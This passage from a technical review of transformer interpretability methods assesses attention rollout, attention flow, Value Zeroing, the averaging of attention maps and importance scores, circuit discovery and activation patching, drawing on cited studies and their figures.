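| cabinets | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.4 |
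| blank | 0 | 0.40 | 0.5 |

The layer 2 map gives "cabinets" the most weight, but both methods rank "key" above it because the "cabinets" position had already attended mostly to "key". Flow scores don't sum to 1, since the method calculates each one separately and can use the same pipe's capacity for several tokens.

Neither method accounts for what the heads copy. Suppose the OV circuit in layer 2 copies only the part of the "cabinets" vector that came from the word itself. Then no information about "key" reaches the blank through that position, and the model may well predict a plural verb. If the circuit instead copies only the part that layer 1 added, information about "key" does reach the blank. The attention maps are the same in both cases, so rollout and flow give the same results for both. Both methods also leave out the MLPs and normalisation, and neither can show two contributions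 cancelling, because all their numbers are positive.

### How well do they predict what matters?

Abnar and Zuidema replaced each input token with an "unknown" marker, measured how much the probability of the right answer changed, and compared the result with the attention scores. These are the average rank correlations over 2,000 sentences:

| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
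| Single map | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, both methods did far better than the attention map. But the first layer's map did about as well as either method did with all six layers, which suggests that much of this model's computation happened in layer 1. In that layer, rollout differs from the plain map only in the added residual weight, which lowered the correlation from 0.69 to 0.32. The choice of ½ for that weight therefore matters a lot, and it is only an assumption.

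Rollout and flow did much worse on pretrained models. In a smaller version of BERT that classified the sentiment of film reviews, Abnar and Zuidema found correlations with gradients of 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, compared with 0.09 for the last layer's attention map. In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) removed one token at a time from film reviews and measured the effect on BERT's output. Rollout's correlation with these effects was 0.08 on one dataset and 0.04 on another. A method that also holds the attention weights fixed but follows the value vectors and the MLPs reached 0.52 and 0.26. This suggests that rollout's main weakness is that it ignores the value vectors and the MLPs.

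Abnar and Zuidema point out that in models that generate text, every later position can attend to early tokens, so rollout and flow both favour those tokens unless this is corrected for. The computation needed for flow also grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, and *AtMan* (2023) rules it out for large language models. That paper adapted rollout to such a model and tested how well it located the relevant text in a question-answering dataset. Rollout's mean average precision was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method, which manipulates attention and measures the effect.

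### Rollout in very deep models

With enough layers, rollout can stop distinguishing between positions. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, trained transformers with 3 to 20 layers to predict people's ages from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements, each with its own position. They averaged rollout over the test data and measured the largest difference between any two of its rows:

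κ = ½ max ‖r_i − r_k‖₁

This number is 0 if all rows are identical and 1 if two rows don't overlap. It fell from 0.17 with 3 layers to 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20. All the models predicted age about equally well, explaining about 69% of the variance at these three depths.

Much of the collapse seems to come from how rollout represents the residual connection. If every position in a layer attended identically, the attention part of Â would have identical rows, and only the identity part would make the rows of Â differ. Each layer would then halve κ, and 20 layers would reduce it to (½)²⁰, or about 0.000001. The measured values fell by almost exactly half per layer. If rollout weighted the residual connection at 90% instead of 50%, the same calculation would give a κ of 0.12 at 20 layers. Rollout's identical rows are therefore weak evidence that positions had become indistinguishable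 in the model itself.

Training did affect the shared row, which was close to uniform in untrained models and clearly less so in trained ones. But Biccari and colleagues don't treat the row as an explanation of the predictions. Its ranking of all 72 measurements had almost no correlation with a gradient-based ranking, although the top six partly overlapped.

### Value Zeroing

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced Value Zeroing, which measures the output of a whole layer instead of calculating with weights. To find how much position i depends on position j, it does the following:

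1. Run the layer normally and record the output vector y_i.
2. Set the value vector of position j to zero in every head, but keep all queries, keys and attention weights.
3. Run the rest of the layer, including the MLP, and record the new output y_i′.
4. Calculate the score C_ij = 1 − cos(y_i, y_i′).

Removing the token altogether would also change the attention weights on the other positions, as in the attention sink example. Value Zeroing avoids this, and its score reflects the copied vectors, the residual connection, normalisation and the MLP.

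The paper tested Value Zeroing on sentences in which one word determines the right answer, such as "pictures" in "The pictures of Martha [do/does] not disgust Anne". BERT was right in 96% of cases, so it must have used these cue words. Yet its raw attention weights highlighted them less than random scores did. Value Zeroing highlighted them more than the other methods that measure mixing within a layer.

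The paper then combined the scores from all layers and compared them with the effect of blanking out each word. The table gives the rank correlations for BERT as released and after further training on the task.

| Scores in each layer | Released BERT | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Value-weighted attention | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

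All four rows use rollout to combine the layers, so the multiplication itself can be somewhat useful if its inputs are better than attention weights. Even so, a correlation of 0.31 leaves most of the ranking unexplained.

Within a single layer, Value Zeroing removes whatever information a position holds by then, so it still measures dependence on a mixture of inputs rather than on a single word. A large change in a layer's output may also have no effect on the answer if later layers don't use it. Checking for an effect requires following the change through to the model's output.

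### An attempted replication in 2026

Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, set out to study abstraction with attention maps, for example how a model represents that a Labradoodle is a dog. Following a standard procedure, they extracted the maps of every head in every layer for short sentences, drew heat maps and arc diagrams, and compared the strongest links between words with the expected relations. They also tried averaging over heads and layers. They describe the models only as transformer language models with several heads, and BERT is the only one they name.

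The procedure assumes that the vector at each position still represents the word that was there at the start. Abdelhalim and colleagues tested this by comparing each position's vector with its original embedding. The similarity had dropped substantially by the middle layers, so a strong link between two positions was no longer evidence of a relation between the two original words. They also shuffled the token embeddings, swapped positions and added noise to the attention scores. The pictures still looked linguistically structured, so a plausible picture was not evidence of such a relation either.

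They give no figures for this part of the work, so it is hard to know how serious the failure was. The drop in similarity is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Brunner and colleagues found a similar decline in BERT when they compared vectors directly, but could still recover nearly all the tokens with a linear map. A pattern that survives shuffling is not always a bad sign either, since a previous-token head should show the same stripe for any text. The most convincing part is the general lesson that someone who finds a meaningful pattern should check whether it disappears when the input no longer has meaning.

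### Models that attend over their own layers

Rollout requires a guess about how much each layer keeps from earlier ones. In a recent design called Block Attention Residuals, the model calculates this itself. An ordinary residual stream adds up the outputs of all earlier layers with equal weight. In the new design, each attention layer and MLP uses a softmax to weight the original embeddings, summaries of earlier blocks of layers, and the current block. One can read these weights directly, like an attention map over depth.

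In *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, Javadov (2026) tested whether the routing weights explain anything, using a 28-layer model with 0.6 billion parameters trained with this design. The model read two to four pairs of names and values, then picked the value for one of the names from four options. Javadov removed one kind of source at a time, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1, and measured how much the log-probability of the right answer fell.

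| Source | Weight in attention blocks | Effect of removal | Weight in MLPs | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 6.38 |
| Older blocks | 0.37 | 1.89 | 0.08 | −0.19 |
| Previous block | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Current block | 0.34 | 2.44 | 0.60 | 1.25 |

The source with the largest weight is never the one with the largest effect. In the MLPs, the original embeddings have less than half the current block's weight but five times its effect. Removing the previous block makes almost no difference, even though it gets 9 to 10% of the weight.

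Part of this mismatch may come from averaging over layers. The weights in the table are averages over the model's full depth, but nearly all the effect of the embeddings arises in the first third. The weights might match the effects better in a layer-by-layer comparison. The rescaling also strengthens the remaining sources, so the effects don't measure the loss of one source alone. The results come from a single trained model that answered only 54% of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%.

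As a control, Javadov loaded an ordinary model of the same size into the same code and replaced learned routing with a fixed rule. This model also produced routing weights, with 84% of the weight on the current block, but they were the same for every input and followed entirely from the rule. A model can therefore produce routing weights without having learned to use them. Javadov recommends treating the weights as hypotheses to test by intervention, as Kadem and Zheng do with ordinary attention maps.

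### Is attention more diffuse in deeper layers?

Repeated mixing can make positions more alike, so we might expect attention maps to become flatter with depth. *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* (2026) summarises rank collapse, in which the vectors in attention-only networks converge extremely fast as layers are added. The nearly uniform attention in the upper layers of Abnar and Zuidema's model also fits this expectation.

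Recent measurements suggest that the amount of mixing in language models varies with depth. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) describes broad mixing in the early layers. From about 20% to 85% of the model's depth, heads attend mostly to a sink and mixing almost stops. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) reports the same sequence in an ordinary transformer, where entropy starts high, drops sharply in the middle and rises suddenly at the end.

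*Sparse Growing Transformer* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a three-phase pattern of entropy across the layers of every open model it examined. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) reported that entropy in LLaMA-1B was 2.32 to 2.79 in the most diffuse layers and 1.02 to 1.38 in the most focused, which included layers 2 and 3 as well as 13, 14 and 16. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) found that entropy decreased with depth in a few selected cases, but cautioned that the sample was too small for general conclusions. These studies don't all measure entropy the same way, so their curves aren't directly comparable, but none shows attention becoming steadily more diffuse with depth.

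Rank collapse can occur with either diffuse or concentrated attention. A map has rank one when all its rows are identical. This happens if every position attends uniformly to all positions, but also if every position puts all its weight on the first token, a case that *When Attention Collapses* (2024) analyses. Entropy is at its maximum in the first case and zero in the second.

Sharper maps are not necessarily more useful. In Qwen3-0.6B, Chen and colleagues found that low-entropy heads mostly behaved like attention sinks, while high-entropy heads spread attention selectively over relevant tokens across the whole text. Disabling the high-entropy heads damaged performance most.

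If sinks halt mixing for much of a model's depth, column labels could be more accurate in current language models than the figures for BERT suggest. The difference may be small, since many of BERT's heads also put much of their attention on a separator token. Repeating the measurements of Brunner and colleagues on a current model, layer by layer, would show whether the labels are more accurate and by how much.

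## What does averaging attention over a test set hide?

An attention map can also look diffuse because it is an average. Researchers often average a head's maps over a test set to cancel out the quirks of individual inputs, but this can blur attention that is sharp on every input.

Suppose a model looks up one of 16 memory cells. The test set has equally many examples for each cell, and in every example one head puts all its weight on the cell that the address points to. The attention row for the output position then has an entropy of 0 in each example. In the average map, each cell has a weight of 1/16, so the entropy is log₂ 16, or 4 bits, which is the maximum for 16 cells. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that the head spreads its weight evenly over the cells.

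### Where the extra entropy comes from

If every example counts equally, then

entropy of the average row = average entropy of the rows + I(X; J)

Here X is the example, J is a position drawn at random according to the head's weights, and I(X; J) is their mutual information, the amount by which knowing the example reduces uncertainty about the position. The identity follows from the definition, I(X; J) = H(J) − H(J | X). The average row is the distribution of J when the example is unknown, so its entropy is H(J). The average entropy of the individual rows is H(J | X). Mutual information is never negative, so the entropy of the average row is at least the average entropy of the individual rows.

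Three heads in the 16-cell task could have exactly the same average map:

| What the head does in each example | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weight on the addressed cell | 4 bits | 0 | 4 bits |
| Half on the addressed cell, half spread over the rest | 4 bits | 2.95 bits | 1.05 bits |
| Equal weight on all cells | 4 bits | 4 bits | 0 |

*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer for tabular data, computes the entropy of each row before averaging, because averaging first systematically overestimates entropy.

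A large I(X; J) shows that the head attends to different positions in different examples, but not that it follows the address. If T is the addressed cell, the mutual information splits into two parts:

I(X; J) = I(T; J) + I(X; J | T)

I(T; J) measures the variation in attention associated with the address, and I(X; J | T) measures the variation among examples with the same address. For the sharp head in the table, I(T; J) is the full 4 bits. If the head attended to a cell based on the memory's contents, regardless of the address, I(T; J) would be 0, even though its rows could be just as sharp and its average just as flat. Estimating this split requires many examples per address, because with one example each, all the variation would count as I(T; J).

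An older and simpler check is attention variability, which Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, introduced to separate heads that respond to content from heads that respond only to position. *Improving word mover's distance by leveraging self-attention matrix* (2022) gives the formula, where m_ij is the average weight and the sums run over all examples and positions:

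V = Σ |α_ij(x) − m_ij| / (2 Σ α_ij(x))

The three heads in the table have variabilities of 0.94, 0.44 and 0. A value near 0 means that the average map describes each example well. A high value means only that it doesn't, and the head can still follow a single, simple rule, as the one with 0.94 does.

### Aligning maps before averaging

The obvious fix is to relabel the columns before averaging, so that column 0 is always the addressed cell, column 1 is the cell after it, and so on. The sharp head's average then has all its weight in column 0 and an entropy of 0, while the average for the head that puts half its weight on the addressed cell has half its weight in column 0.

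*Physics of Language Models* (2023) uses this method on models trained on strings from artificial grammars. Many heads in these models give more weight to certain distances whatever the text is, so the study first subtracts each head's average weight at each distance. It then averages the remaining weights, with the maps aligned on the tokens where grammatical phrases end. The average peaks at the phrase ends and drops quickly at neighbouring tokens, a pattern that an average by position would have hidden.

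Aligning attention maps before averaging only works if you know the target, and it can hide patterns that the ordinary average shows. A head that attends to cell 0 in every example is clear in the ordinary average, but aligning by address spreads its attention evenly over all 16 columns. Both versions are worth plotting.

An aligned average can also mix examples in which the head behaves differently. Suppose a head attends sharply when the address points to either of two cells, and uniformly when it points to any of the other 14. Its average weight on the target is 0.18, the same as that of a head that puts 0.18 on the target in every example. Towell suspected this kind of division of labour between heads in his pointer model, then ruled it out. Similarly, a Llama 2 head that is dormant on Wikipedia text and active on code would look half dormant when averaged over a test set that mixes the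 two.

If the target is unknown, aligning each map on its own strongest position produces a peak even from noise. If a head's rows were random, with every possible set of 16 weights equally likely, the strongest cell would average 0.21 and the others 0.05 each. The target therefore has to come from the task, or at least from something other than the map.

### Three-digit addition

*Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) uses both kinds of map. Kruthoff trained small transformers to add two three-digit numbers with a sum below 1,000. Each digit is a token, and the input ends with three equals signs, where the model outputs the three digits of the answer.

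For the one-layer models, Kruthoff averaged the maps over the test set. During training, the heads suddenly switched to a staircase pattern that links digits with the same place value, such as the two tens digits. Averaging doesn't hide this pattern, because the model has to combine the two tens digits whatever their values.

Carrying does depend on the digits, so for a two-layer model Kruthoff split the examples into five cases, according to which places carry. In the second layer, one head brings in information from the place to the right, which the model needs to determine whether to carry a one. The position for the hundreds digit attends to the two tens digits when only the tens carry, and the position for the tens digit attends to the two units digits when only the units carry. Averaging over all sums would blend these patterns into one that matches none of the cases, and the common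 cases would dominate it. Counting all 500,500 sums gives the shares below, and the case in which a carry runs through a nine makes up only 4%.

Kruthoff also removed parts of the two-layer models, which all add perfectly when intact. The table gives the tens-digit accuracy, averaged over six training runs, after he removed either the more important second-layer head or the last MLP. The bottom row is the average across cases, weighted by their shares.

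| Case | Example | Share of sums | Without the head | Without the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 123 + 456 | 33% | 31% | 95% |
| Only the tens carry | 152 + 371 | 22% | 49% | 99% |
| Only the units carry | 125 + 348 | 22% | 100% | 10% |
| Both carry | 157 + 268 | 18% | 100% | 1% |
| Units carry through a nine | 157 + 248 | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| All sums | | 100% | 66% | 56% |

The overall accuracies are fairly close, but the errors are opposite. Without the head, the model often adds a one to the tens digit when it shouldn't, while without the MLP it fails to add a one when it should. Kruthoff concludes that the head helps determine whether to carry and the MLP performs the carry, which would be hard to infer from the overall accuracies alone.

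The table's accuracies are also averaged over training runs. Where the models without the head were unsure, accuracy averaged 31% and 49% but varied between runs by about 38 percentage points. With a spread that wide, some of the models probably add the extra one almost always and others almost never, so "unsure" may describe the models as a group better than it describes any one of them.

For Llemma, a language model with 7 billion parameters trained for mathematics, Kruthoff plotted both the average and the variance of the attention weights over 1,000 sums. The average maps of its two most important addition heads show staircases, and most of the variance lies on those same staircases. So the heads link the right digits, but how strongly they link them varies from sum to sum. A variance map takes almost no effort to make and would be a useful addition to most averaged attention maps.

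### Retrieval heads that change from token to token

Researchers also use averages to choose which attention heads to study. Retrieval heads copy information from somewhere in a long text, and researchers usually find them by counting how often each head does this across many texts. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, asked whether the heads with the highest counts are the ones active when the model produces a particular token.

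The model had to repeat a random identifier hidden in a long text. A head counted as active at a given step if its highest attention weight was on a token of the identifier and the model then produced that same token. The active heads were compared with the static top 20, the 20 heads that retrieve most often on average, using Jaccard similarity. This is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

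| Model | Active heads per step | Heads active at least once | Similarity to top 20 | Estimated share of active heads in top 20 | Estimated share in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 | 238 of 1,024 | 0.35 | 66% | 96% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.7 | 149 of 672 | 0.31 | 73% | Over 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.2 | 415 of 1,152 | 0.46 | 63% | 91% |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.2 | 172 of 1,600 | 0.21 | 73% | 99% |
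| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 | 176 of 768 | 0.18 | 66% | 99% |

The similarities could not have been very high. With 13 active heads and 20 on the list, the maximum is 13/20, or 0.65, reached when every active head is on the list. If k of the n active heads are on the list, the similarity is k/(n + 20 − k), and solving for k gives the estimates in the table. These estimates are rough because they assume every step is average, but they suggest that about two-thirds of the active heads were in the top 20.

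Lin and colleagues also compared the active heads with the top 50 and top 100. The similarity had to fall further because the list grew and the number of active heads didn't, but they took the drop as evidence that the active heads don't simply rotate within a larger fixed pool. By the same calculation, over 90% of the active heads in every model belong to the top 100. The averages therefore seem to identify the pool quite well, but they don't show which of its heads are active at a given moment, and that changes quickly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity between the active heads at consecutive steps was 0.28, so about 6 of 13 would typically stay active for the next token. The definition of an active head may exaggerate this turnover, since a head stops counting as active as soon as its weight on the right token drops slightly below its weight on another one.

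To test whether the heads active at a given step matter, Lin and colleagues ran the model once at each step, noted the active heads, masked them and generated the token again. In Llama-3.1-8B, this damaged retrieval far more than masking the same average number of static or random heads. In another test, on a 5,000-token text, they masked increasing numbers of active heads. Accuracy fell from 100% to 0% with 20 masked, even though between 4.5 and 7 of the static top 20 became new retrieval heads once at least 5 were masked.

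This is good evidence that the static heads can't fully replace the dynamic heads, but the comparison favours the dynamic ones. The procedure picks them again for each token, using the token the model is about to produce, while the static set never changes. Accuracy is also a strict measure here, because the whole identifier has to be right. If the identifier were 20 tokens long and the model got each one right 90% of the time, only 12% of the answers would be correct.

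A practical test gave more mixed results. Lin and colleagues used five heads to choose which parts of a text the model could see while answering questions from HotpotQA. Predicting the heads separately for each step, instead of using a static set, raised the F1 score from 0.51 to 0.56 for Llama-3.1-8B and by less than 0.02 for three other models, but lowered it from 0.54 to 0.50 for Llama-3.2-3B.

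### Importance scores can cancel

Besides attention weights, researchers average importance scores. An importance score estimates how much the model's output would change if a component, or a connection between two components, took the value it has on another input. Circuit-finding methods compute this score for every connection, average it over the test set and keep the connections with the highest averages.

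Attention weights are never negative, so averaging can dilute them but not cancel them. Importance scores can be positive or negative, so they can cancel. If a connection has a score of +100 at one position and −100 at another, the total is 0, and the connection looks irrelevant although it matters at both. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that this can happen within a single example, before any averaging over the test set.

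Two methods of ranking the connections in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, gave different results on indirect object identification. One method added up the scores over positions before taking absolute values, so opposite signs could cancel. The other took absolute values first. The two rankings disagreed on 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, compared with only 3.9% for rankings made by the same method from different parts of the data.

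Summing scores over positions can also favour the wrong connections even when no scores cancel. A connection that scores 12 at each of 10 positions totals 120, so it ranks above one that scores 100 at a single position. When Haklay and colleagues compared summing over positions with taking the largest score, the rankings disagreed on 17.5% of the top 1% of connections.

Their remedy is a version of alignment in which they score each connection separately at each position and label parts of the text by role, so that examples of different lengths can be compared. For example, "war" in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" and "Black Plague" in another sentence both get the label "subject". On a task with sentences like these, circuits that distinguish positions were as faithful as ordinary ones while using orders of magnitude fewer connections. Positive and negative scores can still cancel, though,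 because the method adds them up within each labelled part and then averages over examples.

### One circuit for two tasks

Averaging importance scores also assumes that the model handles all the examples in the same way. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested what happens when it doesn't. They searched for a single circuit on an even mix of two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the object in one of the boxes.

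They measured a circuit's faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the difference between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one. G is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the model with the whole circuit disrupted as well. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the full model. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with circuits containing 5% of the connections:

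| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Mixture of both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither the circuit for addition nor the one for entity binding works for the other task, but the circuit from the mixture works for both. It is mostly the two circuits combined. Of its connections, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a circuit is one mechanism.

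A single task might contain a mixture like that of addition and boxes without anyone intending it. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, complexity or type of content. For 136 pairs of variants across three models, they checked whether the circuit found on one variant was about as faithful on the other as the other variant's own circuit, allowing for noise.

| Task | Pairs | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
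|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Indirect objects | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transfer both ways, but three-quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, so the total mostly reflects that task. In the other three tasks combined, 15 of 35 pairs transfer both ways. The differences in faithfulness can be large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item in the list scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

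Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the examples before averaging. They recorded which connections mattered in each example, clustered the examples by these records and found a circuit for each cluster. In the 7 pairs without transfer, nearly all the examples fell into clusters dominated by one variant. The circuits from the clusters showed a clear division between the variants in 4 of these pairs and a weaker one in a fifth, while random groups showed a division in 2. For the other 129 pairs, clustering wasn't consistently better than random groups, so the method seems to find large differences but not subtle ones.

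### The same attention for different reasons

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, start without averaging. Their method traces a circuit for each prompt from a single run of the model. When a head attends strongly from one token to another, the method splits the attention score into contributions from earlier components and removes the largest until the attention weight falls below a threshold. It then repeats this for the heads among those components, working back towards the input.

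They applied this to indirect object identification and grouped the resulting circuits by similarity. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, another small language model, they formed more and smaller groups that followed the wording of the sentence. The two models would therefore need different groupings before averaging.

In GPT-2, head 9 of layer 9 attends from the last token to the name that the model should output, whether that name comes first or second in the pair, but different signals lead it there in the two cases. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item of a pair, and head 9 responds to this mark. When the right name comes first, that mark would point to the wrong person, and the head relies on more general cues about repeated structure.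 The signals in the two cases point in partly opposite directions.

Aligning the maps by role wouldn't reveal this, because the aligned average and the separate maps for the two orders would all show strong attention to the right name. The difference is in the inputs to the QK circuit, which attention maps don't contain. The descriptions of these signals are less certain than the grouping, because a language model wrote and judged them. In Franco and colleagues' own test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 had a description that fitted better than chance, but only 31% did in the larger Gemma-2 2B.

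### Different circuits, same computation

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give a good reason not to conclude that models use a different mechanism for every kind of prompt. They had five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, copy a token from an earlier occurrence of a repeated sequence. The task was the same in all five conditions, but the tokens came from one of four frequency bands, from rare words to common ones, or from a mixture. Three separate searches for each model and condition gave 75 circuits.

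Connections that appeared in only one band's circuit helped with all the bands, even though the circuits looked specialised. In every model, two circuits from the same band shared slightly more connections than two from different bands, with Jaccard similarities of 0.385 and 0.366 in the largest model. But when Makou and colleagues added the single-band connections to the core common to all conditions, accuracy on the other bands rose 81 to 97% as much as on the band they came from. In all but the smallest model, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between that core and the full circuit.

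Makou and colleagues also swapped activations between bands at the position where the model answers. In models above 70 million parameters, the output then followed the swapped-in example at least 94% of the time, and swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within one. Their explanation is that a model has several routes that can do the same job, and a search that removes connections one by one has to keep some and drop others. Small differences in the data can determine which routes it keeps.

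To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on the first token, either copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table. Separate interventions confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In these models, connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

This weakens some of the evidence for different mechanisms. Circuits for the same band in the largest Pythia model had a similarity of only 0.385 and still worked equally well on each other's data. Rai and colleagues' circuits that didn't transfer in either direction had a median similarity of 0.45, so their low overlap proves little, although the two studies used different search methods. Transfer in only one direction is also ambiguous. In the largest Pythia model, circuits from the rarer bands reached 92%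 accuracy on common words, while circuits from the more common bands reached 72% on rare ones, without any sign of a different mechanism. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger, but Rai and colleagues' circuits were all the same size, so that explanation doesn't fit them. The best evidence for different mechanisms is therefore the 7 of 136 pairs that didn't transfer in either direction, which is far fewer than the 93.

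The studies also varied their inputs in different ways. Replacing common words with rare ones doesn't change what a copying model has to do, but changing the order of two names or an item's place in a list may well. Makou and colleagues didn't test for the kinds of differences that Haklay and colleagues and Franco and colleagues found, which were between token positions or between signals inside a component.

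### When averaging is legitimate

Averaging is safest when a head does the same thing at the same positions in every input, as the previous-token heads and Kruthoff's staircases do. Attention variability or a variance map can confirm this. Averaging over inputs can also preserve patterns that are hard to notice in a single map. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes three early heads that attend mostly to the start token, whose value vector is always the same. They still write the current position into the residual stream, apparently by varying how much weight they give the start token. This weight depends on the position and not on the text, so averaging over texts keeps the pattern, but averaging over positions would erase it.

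If the relevant position moves between examples, it is reasonable to align the maps on that position and then average them, as long as the aligned maps don't vary much. If they do vary, the examples probably need to be split into groups, such as by carries or word order. The groups should be defined by the task, or found in one half of the data and tested on the other, because clustering will find groups whether or not they are meaningful.

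Low variability doesn't show that the average row can stand in for the individual rows, because a small difference in weights can decide the answer, as in Adhikari's two-head model. A more direct test is to run the model with each attention row replaced by the average row and check whether its answers change. In the 16-cell task, suppose the sharp head copies +1 from a cell containing 1 and −1 from a cell containing 0. With the ordinary average, the head would output the mean of all 16 values, and accuracy would fall from 100% to about 60%, the score for guessing the more common bit. With the aligned average, shifted to the addressed cell in each example, every answer would stay the same.

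## Which interventions recover a mechanism that attention does not show?

Besides checking an averaged map, interventions can test things that no map contains, such as what a head copies and which later component uses it. Four common ones, from the coarsest to the most specific, are:

| Intervention | If the output changes | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Change part of the input | The output depends on that part, by some route | That part alone makes no difference on these inputs. Another part may contain the same information |
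| Patch the residual stream at one layer and position | That vector contains information that later layers use | That vector alone doesn't settle the answer. The information may be spread over several positions |
| Patch one head's output | The head passes on relevant information, directly or through later components | The head may be irrelevant, or another head may do the same job |
| Path patching, which patches only the connection between two components | The second component uses what the first one writes | The first may still act through other components |

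Towell's flip test on the pointer model intervened on the input, so it showed which cell the model used but not how. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends looking for the mechanism by patching the residual stream first, then smaller components, and finally paths.

Activation patching can be done in two directions. Denoising copies an activation from a clean run into a corrupted one to test whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. Noising copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean one to test whether the original activation was necessary.

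In their made-up example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron raises the logit of "Prize" if both words are there. Noising the head, the neuron or the vector for "Peace" prevents the correct answer, so noising finds all three. Denoising the head alone doesn't restore the answer, because "Peace" is still missing. A null result from denoising therefore doesn't show that the head is irrelevant.

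Patching detects only components that handle the difference between the two inputs. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which it continues with a number 88.1% of the time. Patching one head with its activation for a different number left the rate at 88.0%, while adding random noise to the number's vector before it reached the head lowered the rate to 82.5%. They suspect that the head helps to recognise that a number is present, which stays true when one number replaces another.

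The choice of measure also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers to the probability of the right answer, because adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But the logit difference can mislead in a corrupted run, where the wrong answer usually has a high logit. A patch that merely damages the model may lower that logit and look like a partial repair.

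### Following a value through a program

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million parameters on short programs. Each program has 16 assignments, such as "b = 8" or "q = b", and a 17th line that asks for the value of one variable. Finding that value takes one to four steps, or hops, and the other assignments are distractors. The model answered correctly on over 99.9% of 49,000 test programs.

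Take a program that contains "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q" and ends with the query "#z:". Wu and colleagues replaced the 8 with another digit, ran the model on the changed program, and copied activations from that run into the original one. If the answer switched to the new digit, the activation contained the value. When the number wasn't on one of the first two lines, they found it at these places:

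| Position | Layers where patching finds the value |
|---|---|
| The number itself ("8") | 6 |
| Right-hand side of the second assignment ("b") | 7 and 8 |
| Right-hand sides further along the chain ("q") | 8 and 9, more weakly |
| The variable in the query ("z") | 10 |

Patching individual heads then identified the ones that move the value. Head 6.5 (head 5 in layer 6) accounts for most of the first hop, and head 7.7 for some of it. Heads 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 carry out the second and third hops, and heads 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 move the value to the final colon, where the model answers. Because head 8.3 takes part in two hops, the model probably represents the value similarly at each step.

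If the number is on line 1 and the chain has at least two hops, the model mostly skips the chain and copies the number straight to the colon in layer 1. It learned this shortcut early in training, when picking the number on the first or second line raised its accuracy from 12% to 56%. That often works because long chains tend to start early in the program. The model later learned to follow chains, and the line-2 shortcut faded, but the line-1 shortcut remained. For programs with the answer on line 1, patching the colon's vector at layer 2 changed the answer over 80% of the time for the rest of training.

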